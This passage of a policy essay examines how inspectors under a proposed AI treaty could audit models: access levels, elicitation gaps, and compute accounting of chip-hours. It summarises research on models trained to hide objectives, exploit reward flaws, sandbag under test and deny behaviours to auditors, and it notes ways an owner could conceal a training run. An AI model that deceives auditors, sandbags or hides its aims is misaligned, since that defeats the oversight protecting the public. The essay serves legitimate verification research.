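| Holding a copy | As with supervised access, without a deadline | As with supervised access | As with supervised access | As with supervised access |

In early 2024, outsiders who examined the leading private models mostly had query access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that this was not enough, because the results depend heavily on which inputs the auditor chooses, and a developer that knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Companies had lobbied for the opposite view. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing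 its inputs and outputs.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argued that an informative audit requires at least query access. Query access provides evidence about the actual system, which documents cannot, and exposes less than deeper access does. This is compatible with Casper's argument, since query access may still be too little for some questions.

Casper and colleagues also listed which techniques each kind of access permits. On their list, only copying the weights requires unrestricted access. Holding a copy therefore gives an inspector more time and privacy but no additional method of inspection. This supports the MIRI draft's rule against handing models over.

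More time would help inspectors, and an owner can allow them a month on a secured machine without giving them the model file. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model released in September 2025.

### Why a failed test does not prove that an ability is absent

Inspectors who watch a model break into a test network know it can do so. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, but it may also have refused, run out of time, or needed a better prompt or tool. A test result therefore shows only the minimum a model can do. The difference between that minimum and what the model could do with the best possible help is called the elicitation gap.

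McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, measured part of this gap in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave up to 12 leading models far more computation than usual on seven sets of problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, they allowed 5 million tokens per attempt, about 80 times the usual 64,000. Models could also submit a new answer after a wrong one. On several sets, including those in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics, scores kept rising well past the usual limits.

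Newer models generally gained more from the extra computation. An inspectorate that ran the same short test every year would therefore underestimate how fast AI was improving. This would matter under the MIRI draft, because the technical body's tests are supposed to show whether the treaty's limits need to change. The extra computation helped less on other problem sets. McFadyen and colleagues warn that scores may stop rising because the model has reached its limit or because the rules of the test are holding it back.

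They made five attempts at each task under each set of rules. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, five attempts will all fail 59% of the time. More attempts would help, but a test with 100 tasks, five attempts at each and up to 10 million tokens per attempt could already use 5 billion tokens. An owner worried about distillation would want a much lower token limit, which could hide the ability inspectors were looking for. Running the test in an enclave that released only the scores would let inspectors use many more tokens without seeing the model's answers.

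Even unlimited prompting can miss abilities that further training would reveal. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B, an open Meta model, and then tried to recover it. The original model answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly. The most successful removal method cut this to 26%, about what guessing would achieve, while leaving the model useful for other things. The best prompts raised the score only to 28%, but altering the model's weights or internal activity raised it to 66%.

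An inspector who could only query the model would probably have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Yet 16 steps of further training undid leading removal methods. One method was more resistant, and the model scored only 36% after the strongest attack, but it also had difficulty writing fluently. The experiment used a small model and tested knowledge, which is easier to measure than the ability to carry out a dangerous project.

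Further training does not always make such a difference. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with skilled staff and millions of dollars to spend on computing. The ordinary version scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat human experts. But the retrained version did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and overall it remained behind OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below its "High" risk level.

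Some of the improvement came from removing refusals. Inspectors could have seen that part with query access if the owner had given them a version that did not refuse. Wallace and colleagues also had OpenAI's best training methods, which outside inspectors would lack, so an inspectorate might find less. OpenAI had an interest in a reassuring result, although the nonprofit SecureBio worked with it on some of the biology tests.

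An owner could object that inspectors who train a model are teaching it something new. That is a good defence against an accusation of hiding an ability, but it matters less when a treaty body is deciding whether the model is safe, because if a few hours of training can produce a dangerous skill, anyone who steals the model can produce it too.

### Looking for hidden aims

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden aim, and three found it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, write that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed.

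The experiment covered only one model and four teams, and the teams may have differed in skill as well as access. It also doesn't separate the benefit of access to the weights from the benefit of access to the training data. If the data revealed the model's aim, inspectors under a treaty could get much of the benefit by reading the data, as the MIRI draft allows, without opening the model.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, another open Meta model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to disclose it. One behaviour was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, which a foreign government would want to know about. An AI agent investigated every version 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses each time. The researchers counted an investigation as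 a success if any guess was right.

With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which did not require looking inside the model, raised this to 58%. It used a second AI system to write many varied openings, which the model continued as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. Tools for reading or changing internal activity raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on the models trained most strongly against confession. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

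Inspectors may still need internal access despite these results. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and often failed to use good evidence. In one case an internal tool pointed to competitive programming problems, which were closely related to the hidden behaviour, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Human specialists might have done better. The agent also lacked access to the training data, and that access may have been decisive in Anthropic's experiment. The best tool needed a more flexible interface than a public chatbot provides, so a treaty that grants "query access" should specify what kind of queries inspectors may send.

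A real inspection would be harder in one respect. Every model in *AuditBench* had something to find, and the agent knew it, but a treaty inspector would have to allow for the possibility that a model had no hidden aim. An inspector who made many false accusations for each correct one would soon lose the owner's cooperation.

Detecting a model's lies is a narrower task than identifying its aims. Goyal and colleagues trained small programs to detect lies by four open language models, varying how much of the model's internal activity the programs could use and how many answers they were trained on. They measured how often a program rated a lie as more suspicious than an honest answer. Programs trained on 3,000 answers without internal activity averaged 90%. Adding the activity from one layer of the model raised the average to 98%, and with that layer but only 100 answers, it was 92%. Access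 to deeper layers added little for most of the models.

Owners and inspectors could use this in bargaining. An owner more worried about distillation than about exposing its architecture might prefer to reveal one layer's activity for 100 answers rather than hand over 3,000 answers. But the programs did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, the score fell from 99% to an average of 67%, and for one kind of lie it was no better than guessing. Inspectors could not rely on such a detector unless they already knew roughly how a model was likely to lie.

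Looking inside a model matters less for some questions. In another experiment, the task was to measure whether simple models treated two groups of people equally. The models' answers already contained that information, so asking more questions helped much more than looking inside. Inspectors should therefore decide what they want to know before they negotiate over access.

### Models that behave differently under test

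A treaty inspection would be easy for a model to recognise as a test, and some models might behave better or perform worse as a result. An owner could also train a model to do badly on dangerous tasks during an inspection. In either case, the model would appear harmless to the inspectors.

The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes a contest between two of the institute's teams. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and the other tried to identify them. Methods that relied only on the models' answers had very little success. Examining the models' internal activity worked better, but the first team caused false alarms. Further training on the test task restored the underperforming models to full performance every time. It also improved the others, so the second team could not tell from an improvement that a model had been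 underperforming on purpose.

The underperformance was artificial, and the institute thinks a model that had to reason about when to underperform might be easier to catch. Even so, the result is a strong argument for including supervised access in a treaty. Inspectors who can train a model can recover a hidden ability without proving that anyone hid it. If they may only ask questions, they have no good defence against an owner that has prepared its model for the inspection. Such training requires examples of the task done well, which may not exist for long, open-ended tasks such as running a research project.

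### When the owner refuses all access

An owner may have honest reasons for refusing every tester, so inspectors would need other evidence. The training records are the most informative source, if the treaty already gives inspectors a right to them. They show how much computation the owner declared and what material the model was trained on. Many examples of automated AI research in that material would suggest what the owner was trying to build, but not whether the attempt worked.

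Records can also establish what a model has already done. Goyal and colleagues point out that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in could not query the main model involved. The researchers could still reconstruct much of the attack, but they could not test what the model would do in a different situation.

With the complete code and data, a technical body could repeat the training and test the resulting model. A run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP takes about 140,000 chip-hours on H100s, which costs $420,000 at $3 per chip-hour. The new model would be similar but not identical to the owner's, and it would not reflect anything the owner had done in secret. An owner that had refused a test would surely also object to inspectors training their own model on its data.

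*Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out six layers of evidence for checking how states use AI chips.

| Layer | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Which programs, models and data the chips used | A state may not trust the chips' manufacturer |
| Devices that record traffic between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Engineers still have to develop the devices and the analysis |
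| Sensors for power use and similar signals | Whether the declared work accounts for the chips' activity | Checking the work requires a trusted cluster |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and concealed test results | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and communications | Other states may not be able to check the claims |

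According to the paper, a full version of any one layer could be enough to verify compliance, and several together would make up for each other's failures. It adds that states could probably get around the chip features, traffic recorders and sensors until engineers make substantial progress on them. Those three layers also require access to the chips or the data centre. A treaty may still require an owner that refuses to open its model to accept them. But if the government closes the whole site to inspectors, they must rely mainly on people and intelligence.

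The six layers would not replace tests, because they are meant largely to identify the model, data and code an owner has used so that inspectors can test them. If the owner blocks the tests, inspectors may know exactly which model it has but not how dangerous it is.

Employees are the best indirect source on that question, because they may have seen the results of the company's own tests. Wasil and colleagues suggest protecting and paying whistleblowers, as American financial regulators do. For example, after the bank Merrill Lynch agreed in 2016 to pay $415 million for misusing customers' money, the three people who had exposed it shared $83 million. A government could prevent its citizens from contacting an inspectorate, so Wasil and colleagues also propose regular in-person interviews. Interviewing everyone on a project would make it harder to tell who had disclosed information.

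An employee's account of a test could justify demanding a proper test but could not replace one. The account is second-hand, and the employee may have misunderstood the test or hold a grudge. The company's testers may also have missed the same abilities that outside testers miss.

Intelligence agencies can look for large projects without anyone's permission. Wasil and colleagues describe how agencies could watch for heat from data centres, unusual electricity use and large chip purchases, and how a state could hide these signs, for example by putting a data centre inside a power plant. An agency that obtained a secret test report would learn more about the model, but might be unable to show the report to other governments without exposing its source.

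### Counting chip-hours

If inspectors know how many chips a site has, they can check whether its declared work accounts for all the time those chips could have been running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this compute accounting. The owner keeps a register of jobs, inspectors verify a sample, and the owner must then show that too little chip time is left for a prohibited training run.

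Take a site with 10,000 H100 chips. In 30 days they provide

10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours.

Suppose inspectors can account for all but 300,000 of these, or about 4%. In eight-bit arithmetic an H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, so at half its maximum speed it performs about 10^15. The missing hours could therefore have supplied

300,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 ≈ 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

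That is just above the level at which the MIRI draft bans new training. The owner could have used about 417 chips for the whole month, or all 10,000 for 30 hours.

The margin is narrow enough for the assumptions to matter. The chips work at about half the speed in sixteen-bit arithmetic, so the same hours would supply only about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The draft's other limits are much lower, and inspectors would need far more precise accounts to enforce them.

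| Limit in the MIRI draft | Chip-hours needed | Share of the site's month |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on new training, 10^24 FLOP | About 280,000 | 3.9% |
| Ban on post-training, 10^23 FLOP | About 28,000 | 0.4% |
| Approval and monitoring, 10^22 FLOP | About 2,800 | 0.04% |

An honest owner could easily lose track of 4% of its chip-hours, because chips break, programs crash, and machines wait for work. Power records could help account for those hours, since an idle chip uses less electricity than a busy one. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* doubts that power use alone would reveal what a busy chip was doing if a state were trying to disguise it.

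A dishonest owner might account for every chip-hour by overstating how long its declared jobs take. If the jobs needed 5% less time than it claimed, it would have 360,000 chip-hours free for a secret run. To detect this, inspectors would have to know how fast an efficient program should finish each job, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists as an unsolved research problem. That paper also concentrates on uses of thousands of chips over several months, while the secret run in this example needs only a few hundred chips for one month.

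Slow connections could prevent chips from working together efficiently on a large training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions, because sending text requires little data. But under limits as low as MIRI's, a single group could break the treaty. At the speed assumed here, 128 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 90 days.

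If the inspectors proved that the missing hours went into a training run, they would know that the owner had broken the treaty and roughly how much computation it had used, but not whether the run had produced a powerful model or failed. Even perfect accounts would not show that the owner's older models were harmless.

### Whether limits on computation can replace testing

If limits on training are low enough to prevent dangerous models, as the MIRI draft intends, inspectors can focus on chips and have much less need to open models. A model's behavior cannot distort a count of chip-hours, and the owner reveals fewer secrets. Negotiators can also agree on a numerical limit more easily than on what counts as a dangerous ability.

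*Verifying International Agreements on AI* stresses that proving a model used less computation than a chosen limit does not prove that the limit addresses the danger. Computation is only a stand-in for risk. McFadyen and colleagues found that models also improve when they get more computation while running, which a limit on training computation does not restrict.

Shallow tests could lead negotiators to set the limit too high. In the experiment by Che and colleagues, the model showed almost no knowledge of hazardous biology when tested with prompts alone. A treaty body that relied on that result would have approved a model that could regain most of the missing knowledge with a little further training.

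Inspectors can run, open and retrain publicly released models without asking anyone, so choosing a limit on training computation does not require deep tests of every rival's model. One public model, DeepSeek-R1, took an estimated four times as much computation as the draft's ban allows. If thorough testing of public models above the limit found no dangerous ability, that would be reasonable evidence that models trained within the limit using similar methods were also safe.

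This evidence would go out of date. If training methods improved threefold each year, a model trained at the limit would match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months. Private companies may also have better methods than those behind public models, which inspectors could discover only by testing the companies' own models. The technical body would therefore have to repeat its tests of public models at least once a year and would still need supervised access to private models that used new methods.
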